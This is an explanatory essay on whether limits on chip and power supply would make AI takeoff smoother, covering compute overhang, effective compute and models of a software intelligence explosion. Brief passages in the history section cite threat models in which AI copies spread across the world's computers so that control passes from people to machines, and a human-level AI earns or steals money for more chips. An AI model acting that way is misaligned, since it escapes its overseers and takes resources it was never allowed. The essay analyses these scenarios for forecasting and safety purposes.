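# Does tying AI compute to chip and power expansion make takeoff smoother?

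## What it means for AI growth to be tied to chips and power

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, such as those designed by Nvidia and Google, which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centers with large power supplies. Because chips differ in computing capacity, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from the research group Epoch AI. The data centers housing these chips had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

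Some of that growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world total tripled. A developer can grow faster than the world total only until it uses most of the world's computing power. After that, its compute grows about as fast as the world adds chips, data centers and the power to run them. People disagree about how such a limit would affect AI progress in the years when AI approaches and passes human ability.

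### What the chips do

Developers spend compute on final training runs, experiments, and inference. A final training run produces the model that a company releases. In the experiments that come before it, researchers test ideas at small and medium scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that the company never releases. Inference means running a trained model, either to serve customers or to do research inside the company.

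AI developers spend only a small part of their research and development compute budgets on the final training runs that produce their released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's budget in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. They estimated 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, between runs and after failed jobs.

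Inference competes with research for the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between the two. If the 2024 ratio still held, final training runs used only about a twentieth of the company's total compute. No one outside the companies knows how much inference compute now goes to models that do research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for public data on this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and found none.

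### Stock and flow

The compute stock is all the AI chips in operation at a given moment. The compute flow is the new capacity brought into use per quarter or per year. Reports of "growth in AI compute" may refer to either, and the two can change quite differently.

If a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents included 6 million added in the past year, a 2.5-fold increase in additions would bring 15 million more in the next year, and the stock would also grow 2.5-fold, to 25 million. If the industry instead kept adding 6 million a year, the stock would still rise to 16 million, then 22 million, then 28 million, but its annual growth rate would fall from 60% to 38% to 27%. The stock would stop growing only if additions ceased or did no more than replace chips that wear out. If chip production stopped growing, the compute available to AI developers would therefore grow more slowly each year, with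 the slowdown spread over several years.

Chips also take time to go into operation after they are sold. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of them were running if the usual delay from sale to operation is three months, and 12 million if it is six. The time from deciding to add capacity to first using it is even longer when the new capacity requires a new chip factory or power supply.

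### Effective compute

AI growth depends on algorithms as well as chips, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so efficiency triples when a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute. In their example, developers could by 2026 match the accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, at predicting text with about one seven-hundredth of the original training time.

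Effective compute combines the two. The researcher Tom Davidson built a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy around this measure, and the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give it as a product:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI found that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace holds, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly software gains from 1.5-fold to tenfold, with several near threefold. A developer whose chip capacity grows 2.5-fold and whose software improves threefold in a year ends it with 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times the effective compute.

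If the stock of chips stays fixed, hardware contributes a factor of one and software still contributes three, so effective compute triples each year. Over two years, it grows ninefold, compared with about 56-fold when the chip stock also grows. Growth continues, but effective compute doubles about every seven and a half months instead of about every four.

The multiplication rests on the strong assumption that software would keep improving threefold a year with no new chips to test ideas on. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has so far depended on continued growth in compute.

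### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang, or slack, is compute that AI developers are not yet using but that already exists or that they could buy quickly. If the overhang is large, a developer with a promising method can move to a much larger training run within months, without waiting for anything to be built.

Writers have also used "overhang" in other ways, which causes some of the disagreement over takeoff. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, an older reference page, uses the word for hardware that can *run* powerful AI. If plenty of it exists when the software arrives, the first powerful system is soon one of many. Training can create this kind of overhang. When a developer finishes a very large run, the training chips become free to run copies of the resulting model, as *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* notes on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone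 Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The forum post *Taboo compute overhang* reports that the author's friends gave different definitions of "compute overhang" when asked. It proposes that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, which is close to the meaning used here. A commenter distinguished overhang before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, from overhang after it. By "post-AGI overhang" the commenter meant the extra intelligence that better algorithms could draw from the compute that trained the first AGI. This room for software improvement can be large even when every chip in the world is in use. Two people may therefore agree that no hardware is idle and still expect very different things to happen next.

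### Speed, continuity and timing

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoff often fail to distinguish how long that period lasts, whether progress within it comes in jumps, and how soon it begins.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by their duration. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) describes his scheme, in which a fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if it roughly follows the path extrapolated from past progress. From here on, smooth progress means passing through every intermediate level at a pace close to trend, and sudden progress means packing years of trend growth into weeks or months.

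Smooth progress can be very fast. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Even in this slow case, output would grow by about 19% a year during the four-year doubling, several times the current rate.

In a simple model from the discussion of *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, while AI output grows at a constant rate of 2.5-fold a year.

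| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.05 | – |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.32 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 36% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 67% |
| 5 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 100% |

Total output nearly triples in the first four years and doubles within a single year only in the fifth, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. It is also perfectly smooth, yet AI goes from a twentieth of human output to five times human output in five years. If AI output instead triples each year, the rate in the original discussion, the economy grows 1.98-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling. That is just short of the doubling the test requires, so this takeoff counts as fast even though its curve is equally smooth. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such a path to the face of Mount Everest,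 which is continuous but very steep. Davidson forecast that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

When takeoff happens is a separate question from how fast or smooth it is. A commenter on *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* imagines that AI good enough to transform the world needs a training run of 3 × 10³³ operations, and that superintelligence needs 10³⁴. Both figures are far larger than any training run to date, so both events might be a long way off. But the second run needs only about three times as much compute as the first, and a developer might get there in a year by steady scaling. Takeoff would then be late and fast, but without a sudden jump. The post argues that smooth takeoffs probably arrive sooner on average, because useful intermediate systems help to build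 their successors.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an early AGI would more likely bring a slow takeoff, "due to less of a compute overhang". His reasoning is that less spare hardware would have accumulated by then for the AGI to expand into.

### The argument in steps

Behind remarks like Altman's is an argument that one can write out as follows.

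1. No slack remains: AI developers already use all the compute that exists or that they could quickly buy.
2. So the largest training runs grow only at the rate at which the supply of compute grows.
3. So AI abilities grow without jumps.

The premise that no slack remains may not be true yet. Epoch AI judges that the five developers with the most AI compute together probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Other users were presumably already using most of the rest, for example to recommend videos or run smaller companies' models. Whether that compute counts as slack depends on how quickly the leading developers could outbid those users.

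Even if they have done so, the largest runs need not keep pace with supply, because a developer chooses how to divide its chips. A developer that gives a tenth of its research compute to final runs could make the next run several times larger by cutting back on experiments, without any new chips. Supply may also grow unsteadily if AI begins to speed up the design of chips or the construction of data centers and power plants.

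The step from steadily growing training runs to steadily growing abilities requires the most assumptions, because the argument up to that point covers only hardware. It assumes that equal steps in effective compute bring roughly equal steps in what AI can do, with no threshold at which a little more compute makes a great difference. It also assumes that software keeps improving at about its present pace. That depends on whether much more research labour, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of experimental compute, and on whether better algorithms still help when nobody can train at a larger scale. Most of all, it depends on whether progress in software would speed up further progress, and for how long.

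People who expect a smooth takeoff think these conditions broadly hold. Hadshar and Lintz (2023) say in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* that a low compute overhang tends towards a slower and more continuous takeoff. People who expect a sudden takeoff point to a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration with compute and human researchers held fixed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, on the same chips.

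## The case that a supply limit makes takeoff smoother

### From spare hardware to scarce hardware

The argument that scarce hardware would make takeoff smoother goes back at least to Shulman and Sandberg (2010), who presented *Implications of a software-limited singularity* at a philosophy conference in Munich. "Singularity" is an older word for roughly what people now call takeoff. The paper examined a forecast by several AI researchers that computers would cheaply exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, and that software for human-level AI would follow within another twenty years.

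Anders Sandberg summarised the talk the next day in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He argued that if hardware is what limits AI, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest computers they can afford will run it. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so an intelligence explosion "will be bounded by the growth of more hardware". If the limit is instead a missing idea in software, chips will go on improving for years after they are good enough. When someone finds the idea, the hardware to run many copies, or much faster ones, will already exist, and the explosion can be sharp. Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff would be soft and a late one sudden, and thought it "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity".

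In 2010, software looked like the main obstacle. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, but Sandberg noted that AI had improved far less. Since then, the field has moved towards being limited by hardware. By early 2024, developers were training models with about a hundred million times as much compute as in 2010, according to *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, and they could not get chips as fast as they wanted.

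At first, writers mostly used the argument as a warning. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, gives "computing overhang" as one of two reasons why control could pass suddenly from people to machines. Once the software existed, AI copies could spread across the world's cheap computers and soon outnumber humans. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added that the owners of a human-level AI might enlarge it many times over by buying more hardware. The reading-group thread *Superintelligence 6* took up this point.

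A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion argued that if hardware is cheap and makes AI better, a developer will have bought plenty of it long before reaching human level, so little would remain to exploit. Another participant considered whether a human-level AI might earn or steal the money for more chips, but thought this would matter only to a tiny project, not to one with a government's budget. People who now expect a smooth takeoff make much the same argument, that competition uses up the easy gains before AI reaches human level.

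Altman used the warning to argue that developers should reach AGI quickly, before much spare hardware has built up. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and pass regulation.

Hadshar and Lintz developed this case in more detail in 2023, as a charitable reconstruction of OpenAI's view that neither of them fully accepted. They thought slack might grow if chip technology leapt ahead or investors suddenly provided far more money. A ban on large training runs would also let unused hardware pile up. They also argued that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, because safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments, which tend to respond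 to problems rather than anticipate them, have something to respond to. A leading company might therefore do well to use up the slack now, even if that brought AGI sooner.

One reader of Sam Altman's essay was puzzled by the reasoning because AI companies in 2023 were still far from the most they could spend on compute, so a very early AGI would have plenty of room to scale up. OpenAI's computing power later grew much faster than the world total, which supports the objection. Altman's argument applies better to an industry that has reached the limits of supply than to the industry of 2023.

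Another reader thought Altman was comparing steady work on AGI with a ten-year delay, after which an AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The argument is stronger on that reading, because delay creates slack only if hardware advances while AI research stands still. A commenter on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* imagines all of humanity hibernating for twenty years and then resuming work. AGI would come twenty years later, but takeoff would be just as fast.

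### A method that repays 100 times more compute

Suppose a developer finds a training method that keeps improving its models as training runs grow to 100 times the size of today's largest. If the developer can get 100 times more compute immediately, it can carry out a run of that size within months.

If there is no slack, its largest run can grow only in line with the supply of compute. At 2.5-fold a year, the run reaches 2.5 times today's size after one year, 6 times after two, 16 times after three, 39 times after four and 98 times after five. In general, if slack lets the developer multiply its compute by *s* at once, and compute then grows by a factor of *g* each year, the remaining wait in years is

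ln(100 / *s*) / ln(*g*)

Other software improvements would shorten the wait. If they continue at threefold a year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation.

| Slack at the start | Wait with chip growth alone (2.5-fold a year) | Wait with software gains as well (7.5-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | months | months |
| 10-fold | 2.5 years | 1.1 years |
| None | 5.0 years | 2.3 years |

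Scarcity therefore adds less time than the chip figures alone suggest, but the difference between a few months and more than two years is still large. Even a partial overhang matters, because tenfold slack lets the developer cover half of a hundredfold increase at once, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The case for smoothness depends on what other people can do in those years. After the first enlarged run, rivals can see that the method works and adopt it, so the developer is less likely to get far ahead. Users find faults in a model 2.5 times the size of its predecessor before the developer trains one 6 times the predecessor's size. Safety researchers can use each generation to help test and control the next. Regulators have several models to examine and more than one chance to intervene. With 100-fold slack, the developer could go from the smallest run to the largest before any outsider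 had seen a model in between.

All this assumes that the developer releases the intermediate models, or at least tells others about them. A company could use each model privately for research and release only the last. Outsiders would then see a jump even though progress inside the company had been gradual. Hadshar and Lintz give this as a reason for developers to release powerful systems rather than hold them back. Even if a company keeps its models secret, its data centers would be hard to conceal, so a supply limit still makes it easier to tell who is scaling up.

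### Slower without being smoother

The supply limit in this example slows progress, but progress could still be sudden if an ability appears only above a certain scale. Suppose some dangerous skill appears only in runs at least 30 times larger than today's. With no slack, the developer's third-year model, at 16 times, lacks the skill, and its fourth-year model, at 39 times, has it. People have had more time to prepare, but they may not have learned from the intermediate models what to prepare for.

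The limit removes one cause of sudden progress, a developer putting a great deal of hardware to use at once. It does not prevent sudden software gains, including a software intelligence explosion, because, as Forethought points out, manufacturing does not limit them.

Supporters of the argument acknowledged that takeoff could speed up later. Sandberg expected even the soft kind of explosion to keep pace with hardware only "at the start". Altman wrote that a transition that began slowly would probably still happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". Both statements are compatible with a takeoff that begins smoothly under a supply limit and becomes sudden once AI systems do most of the research.

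### The dispute over Altman's chip plans

In early 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion for AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* estimated that even 1% of that sum would nearly double a year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Critics thought the plan to make compute far more plentiful contradicted Altman's warning a year earlier about a compute overhang. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that it invalidated the "entire justification for OpenAI's strategy". The article predicted that Altman would never raise $7 trillion, but its author later added in the discussion that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

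Some commenters defended the plan by distinguishing chips in use from idle chips. They argued that if factories speed up and every new chip goes straight into an AI cluster, developers learn from each expansion before making the next. One commenter, who worked on AI chips, contrasted this with a scenario where nobody invests in AI for twenty years while the price of compute halves every two to three years. Compute that cost $7 trillion at the start would then cost about $27 billion, and a single investor could pay for the entire jump. The same commenter argued that today's AI chips suit the kinds of networks companies now use, and might be unable to run a very different and more powerful kind of AI.

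An opponent replied that chip factories can switch products and will make whatever sells best. More factories would also lower the price of general-purpose chips by taking over demand that other factories now serve. More broadly, the opponent argued that takeoff stays slow only while something needed to build dangerous AI is scarce, so someone who believes chips are the scarce input has a strong reason not to make more of them.

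The disagreement is partly about the flow of new chips and partly about the stock of existing ones. Producing chips faster need not create slack today if developers use every chip. But chips run for years, so a later software advance would apply to the whole stock at once. If someone invented an AI researcher that needed ten H100-equivalents to run, a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents could run 2 million copies and a stock of 200 million could run 20 million, even if every chip in both stocks was in use before the invention.

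*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes a related trade-off in which using up one kind of overhang leaves more of another. It adds three quantities on a logarithmic scale:

AI ability = log(money spent) + log(compute per dollar) + log(ability per unit of compute)

Takeoff begins when the combined gains from spending, hardware and software reach a fixed level. If developers reach that level by spending more, they need less hardware and software progress beforehand, which leaves more of it for the takeoff itself. The larger training cluster can also run more AI researchers afterwards.

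In the model, if developers use up their room for extra spending three times as fast before takeoff, takeoff's top speed rises by about a tenth. When the model also counts the extra AI researchers, the top speed more than doubles. The author chose several of the numbers arbitrarily and treats the results as illustrations. If companies would have reached their spending limit before takeoff anyway, spending sooner does not change the top speed. A commenter objected that the model treats the room for extra spending as fixed. In reality, it doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on making AI chips, so developers who use it early give it less time to grow.

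The direction of the model's result is more informative than its numbers. Altman's argument covers the hardware developers have left unused when takeoff begins, but if heavy spending brings takeoff early, more software improvement may remain.

### How slack can return

An industry that uses every chip today may have slack again in five years if hardware grows faster than developers can use it. If research stalled for five years while the supply of compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the next successful method could draw on about 98 times as much compute, which is almost exactly the overhang in the example. A collapse in funding could have a similar but smaller effect, because installed chips would still exist and a developer that found money again could rent or buy them cheaply.

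Supply would probably not keep growing at the same rate, however, because AI companies pay for much of it. AI Impacts' 2023 study *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* notes that AI is a major market for graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip, and the only market for Google's TPUs. If AI companies stopped buying, chipmakers would have less money and less reason to improve these products. Suppose growth in supply stopped and only the price of compute kept falling, by half every two and a half years. After five years, a developer with an unchanged budget could afford a run four times larger. A five-year interruption might therefore create anything from a modest overhang to a very large one, depending mostly on whether chip factories still had customers.

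### Overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts studied whether other technologies had leapt forward after an interruption. It examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from a database with 135 entries and from 21 of its own case studies. It looked for a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, then rapid growth back to the trend as people used inputs that had improved in the meantime.

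The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and, apart from a new record in 1947, did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once someone put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years. It still did not quite return to the earlier trend, and then it paused again. Few people spent much money on the record, which may explain why nobody built a successful jet car sooner.

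Progress in optical cables paused because engineers needed to make three changes at once to reach the next generation, where earlier generations had mostly needed one. Progress then returned fully to the trend, so the data looked even more like an overhang, but the cause of the pause was internal to the technology. AI Impacts also considered alcohol, because the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general improved. It found no usable data on production costs, and Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

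AI Impacts suggested several reasons for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. For instance, American scientists paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the pause the following year. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field that has stopped, and workers in particular are slow to come back. The study concluded that an overhang after a pause in AI is plausible but not the most likely outcome.

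A commenter in a forum discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* proposed warships as a counterexample. Naval treaties restricted construction between the world wars, while aircraft kept improving. The American carrier fleet grew about eightfold during the Second World War, by the commenter's count, which gave small carriers less weight. Another commenter replied that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan. The study's author found the available figures on fleet sizes unreliable and thought they mostly reflected how much countries chose to spend on their navies.

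These results suggest that a temporary pause would be less likely to end in a sudden leap, which weakens one objection to the smooth view. They also weaken the smooth view itself, because if technologies seldom leap forward when slack is available, a lack of slack prevents a leap that was unlikely anyway.

AI may differ from the technologies in the study. A reader of the AI Impacts blog argued that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper. Another commenter in the *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* discussion pointed out that in deep learning, the method behind current AI, researchers have often broken records soon after new hardware let them try more demanding algorithms. This is good evidence that researchers quickly find uses for extra compute,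 but weaker evidence about what they would do with five years' worth at once, because they usually got it gradually, as each generation of chips went on sale.

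## The case that better software can cause a sudden acceleration anyway

Even when chips are scarce, developers can find better ways to use the ones they have. If AI systems take over that search, each improvement gives them more capacity to look for the next. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model for Open Philanthropy included this possibility, and Eth and Davidson argued for it at length in their 2025 report for Forethought.

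### How the loop works

The loop starts when a developer trains an AI system that can do all the work of AI research, from choosing questions to building the next system. The chips used to train the system can then run copies of it. In 2025, Forethought estimated that the chips used to train a leading language model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second.

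The number of copies of a model that a developer can run on its training cluster rises as training runs grow. Under a widely used scaling rule, a developer with 100 times more training compute makes its model ten times larger and trains it on ten times more data. Each copy then needs ten times more compute to run. If training takes as long as before, the cluster must be 100 times more powerful, so it can run ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expected many millions of copies within a few years.

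If the developer puts these copies to work on software, some of their discoveries let models run on less compute, so the same chips can run more copies. Other discoveries make each copy better at research. Eth and Davidson count an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. Either way, the next round of research has more labour without any new chips.

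Adding so many researchers would speed up progress even without a loop. Eth and Davidson estimated that human researchers were doubling the efficiency of AI software about every six months, and guessed that AI researchers might cut this to a month or two. They acknowledged that the first such systems could need a great deal of computing to run. If a system needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Further efficiency gains would reduce the computing needed.

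After this first boost, the pace of progress depends on whether research labour grows faster than the work needed for each further gain. Labour grows as software improves, but each gain takes more work because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

### A toy model of the race

Eth and Davidson illustrate the race with a model in which all progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two researchers, and after another doubling they can run four. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the model, and one and a half times as many in the other.

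| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In the first version, progress slows because the work triples each time the number of researchers doubles. In the second, the first doubling takes two months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. However many doublings there are, they take no more than eight months in total, so in the model software improves without limit within that time. If the work exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months and growth would be steady.

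### The equation of motion

Economists describe the same race with an equation for how technology grows. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI research. It can be written as

growth rate of *A* = δ × *R*^λ / *A*^β

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *R* is the research effort going into it, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one and lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research effort stays the same, growth slows as technology advances, because *A* is in the denominator.

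When AI does all the research, effort depends on the technology itself. Let *Z* be the stock of chips and *c* another constant. The exponent η measures how much better technology increases the research that each chip can do:

*R* = *c* × *Z* × *A*^η

Putting this into the first equation gives

growth rate of *A* = δ × (*cZ*)^λ × *A*^(λη − β)

If λη is larger than β, growth speeds up as technology improves. If it is smaller, growth slows down. Dividing one by the other gives the returns to software research:

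*r* = λη / β

An explosion therefore occurs when *r* is greater than one. The chip stock *Z* affects the initial growth rate but not *r*. In this model, a developer with half as many chips would start more slowly, but its progress would still accelerate.

The same *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* before AI does all the research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubles every twelve months and efficiency doubles every ten months, *r* is 1.2. Some published estimates of *r* are above one and others are below it.

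### How much difference *r* makes

The arithmetic is simplest when β and λ both equal one. *A* is then proportional to the total research done so far, so each doubling of *A* takes twice as much research as the last. Research labour grows by a factor of 2^*r* with each doubling, so each one takes 2 / 2^*r* times as long as the one before.

At *r* = 1.2, labour grows 2.3-fold each time the work doubles, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. Any number of doublings would fit within about 7.7 times the length of the first. At *r* = 0.8, labour grows only 1.7-fold, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last and progress slows. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

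| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 5 doublings | 202 days | 150 days | 116 days |
| Time for 10 doublings | 605 days | 300 days | 174 days |
| Time for 20 doublings | 8.3 years | 600 days | 217 days |
| Time for unlimited doublings | never | never | 232 days |

These are doublings of *A*, and each one brings *r* doublings of software efficiency. Forethought instead counts doublings of software efficiency, each of which takes 11% less time than the last at *r* = 1.2 and 19% more at *r* = 0.8. By either count, successive doublings get faster only if *r* is above 1.

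The paths are close together at first. After five doublings, the explosion is less than three months ahead of the fizzle, so people watching might not know which path they were on. The gap then becomes enormous. In reality, no explosion could go on forever, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and *r* must eventually fall.

*r* seems unlikely to equal exactly one by coincidence, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep it near one by putting up barriers when AI seems to be advancing too fast and removing them when it slows. Governments tightened and loosened restrictions in a similar way during the COVID-19 pandemic.

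Progress could also be sudden when *r* is below one. Eth and Davidson consider a case where *r* is 0.9 and the first software doubling takes only three days, because so many AI researchers start work at once. Software would double about 30 times in the first year, which is roughly five years of progress at the 2025 rate. By the same formula, about 16 of those doublings, or more than two years of progress, would come in the first three months. Progress would then slow, and the second year would bring only about a year and a half's worth. In a milder case, with *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson thought might be similar to the recent yearly gain from software and hardware together.

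None of these cases requires a jump in ability, so even if AI has always advanced in small steps, that is weak evidence against this kind of takeoff.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's earlier model for Open Philanthropy covers hardware as well as software, so it gives a better idea of what a chip shortage would change. It treats takeoff as the gap in training requirements between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times more effective compute to train, but he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

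In a simplified version that leaves out any help from AI, effective compute in the largest training run grows about fivefold a year while developers increase their share of the world's chips, and about 2.5-fold a year once they can't increase it further. Crossing the 10,000-fold gap then takes about eight years, but it would take about ten if developers could not increase their share from the start.

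Scarcity matters more when the gap is small. In the simplified version, a hundredfold gap takes two to three years to cross, but it would take about five if developers could not increase their share of the chips. Davidson wrote in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) that training on a larger share of the world's chips plays a central role in takeoffs that last less than a year. This supports the smooth view, because if developers had no room to increase their share, one of the main causes of a very fast takeoff on the way to full automation would be gone.

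Davidson's full model adds AI that helps with research and with the rest of the economy. Using his best guesses, human investment alone takes about twelve years to cross the gap, and help from AI reduces this to about five. The help begins long before AI can do everything. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, people can spend twice as much time on the other half, so research goes at least twice as fast. It could go up to eight times as fast if AI also does far more of its own half than people used to. In general, if AI does a share *x* of the tasks, the speed-up lies between

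1 / (1 − *x*) and 1 / (1 − *x*)³

| Share of research tasks done by AI | Minimum speed-up | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The exponent of three reflects Davidson's guess about how much unautomated tasks hold back the rest. If AI takes over research gradually, the acceleration should build up over several stages, which would give outsiders some warning.

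The most sudden part of takeoff comes after AGI. Davidson expected AI to go from AGI to far beyond human ability in less than a year unless people chose to slow it down. He reasoned that AGI would increase the labour going into software research more than tenfold, when software was already doubling about once a year. He expected the next doubling to take a month or less, and thought it more likely than not that software progress would then keep accelerating by itself. He also expected AI to be speeding up chip design and production by then, but the acceleration in software did not depend on that.

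Davidson's model therefore suggests that a chip shortage could make progress towards AGI smoother, but that progress could still accelerate suddenly afterwards, much as Altman expected.

### Why scarce chips would make software matter more

A developer can use a new algorithm on existing chips as soon as it has tested the algorithm and, where necessary, trained a new model, so software can still improve quickly when chips are scarce.

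In the earlier example, chips and software contributed similar amounts to growth, with chips growing 2.5-fold a year and software threefold. If AI researchers instead double software efficiency in a month, chips growing at the same rate as before add only about 8% in that month. Halting all chip production would then make little difference to the pace.

The same reasoning applies to the developer that wanted 100 times more effective compute. With no slack, it had to wait 2.3 years for chip growth and ordinary software progress to provide it. If its software's efficiency doubled every month, it would get there in less than seven months on the chips it already had. The supply limit would then no longer give rivals, safety researchers and regulators years to catch up.

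A shortage would also give developers a stronger reason to look for methods that need fewer chips. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI research has favoured methods that use a lot of compute because compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers. If research labour became abundant while compute stayed fixed, methods that rely more on labour could become competitive.

Outsiders would also find this kind of acceleration harder to see than data center construction. Forethought warns that rules based on training compute would soon be out of date, because the same amount of compute would produce much more capable systems. Regulators would need to know how fast research was moving inside the companies and what their unreleased models could do.

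### What the argument assumes

In the equation, AI does all the research, and the result may be different if people still have to do some of it. Tadepalli instead models a gradual process in which AI takes over more and more research tasks but never quite all of them. An explosion is still possible, but only if AI becomes efficient quickly enough to supply the extra labour and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough.

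Neither kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other. If AI becomes more efficient but cannot learn the remaining tasks, human researchers still have to do them, and their pace limits the whole process. If it learns more tasks without becoming more efficient, the developer has to spread the same computing power over more work. The loop can therefore begin before full automation, but a few tasks that are hard to automate could stop it.

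Research also requires experiments, and the simple equation has no separate term for the compute they use. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson acknowledged that his report with Eth had assumed compute for experiments would impose no hard limit, which he thought was probably a little too optimistic. He argued that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments.

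The equation also assumes that software gains do not depend on growing hardware. Researchers made their past discoveries while the largest training runs were getting bigger, and each new scale may have offered easy improvements that nobody had looked for before. A fixed stock of chips would offer no new scales, so the value of *r* measured in those years could be too high for such a period. Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate for this reason and because of the limit on experiments. They put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stayed constant and people did not intervene.

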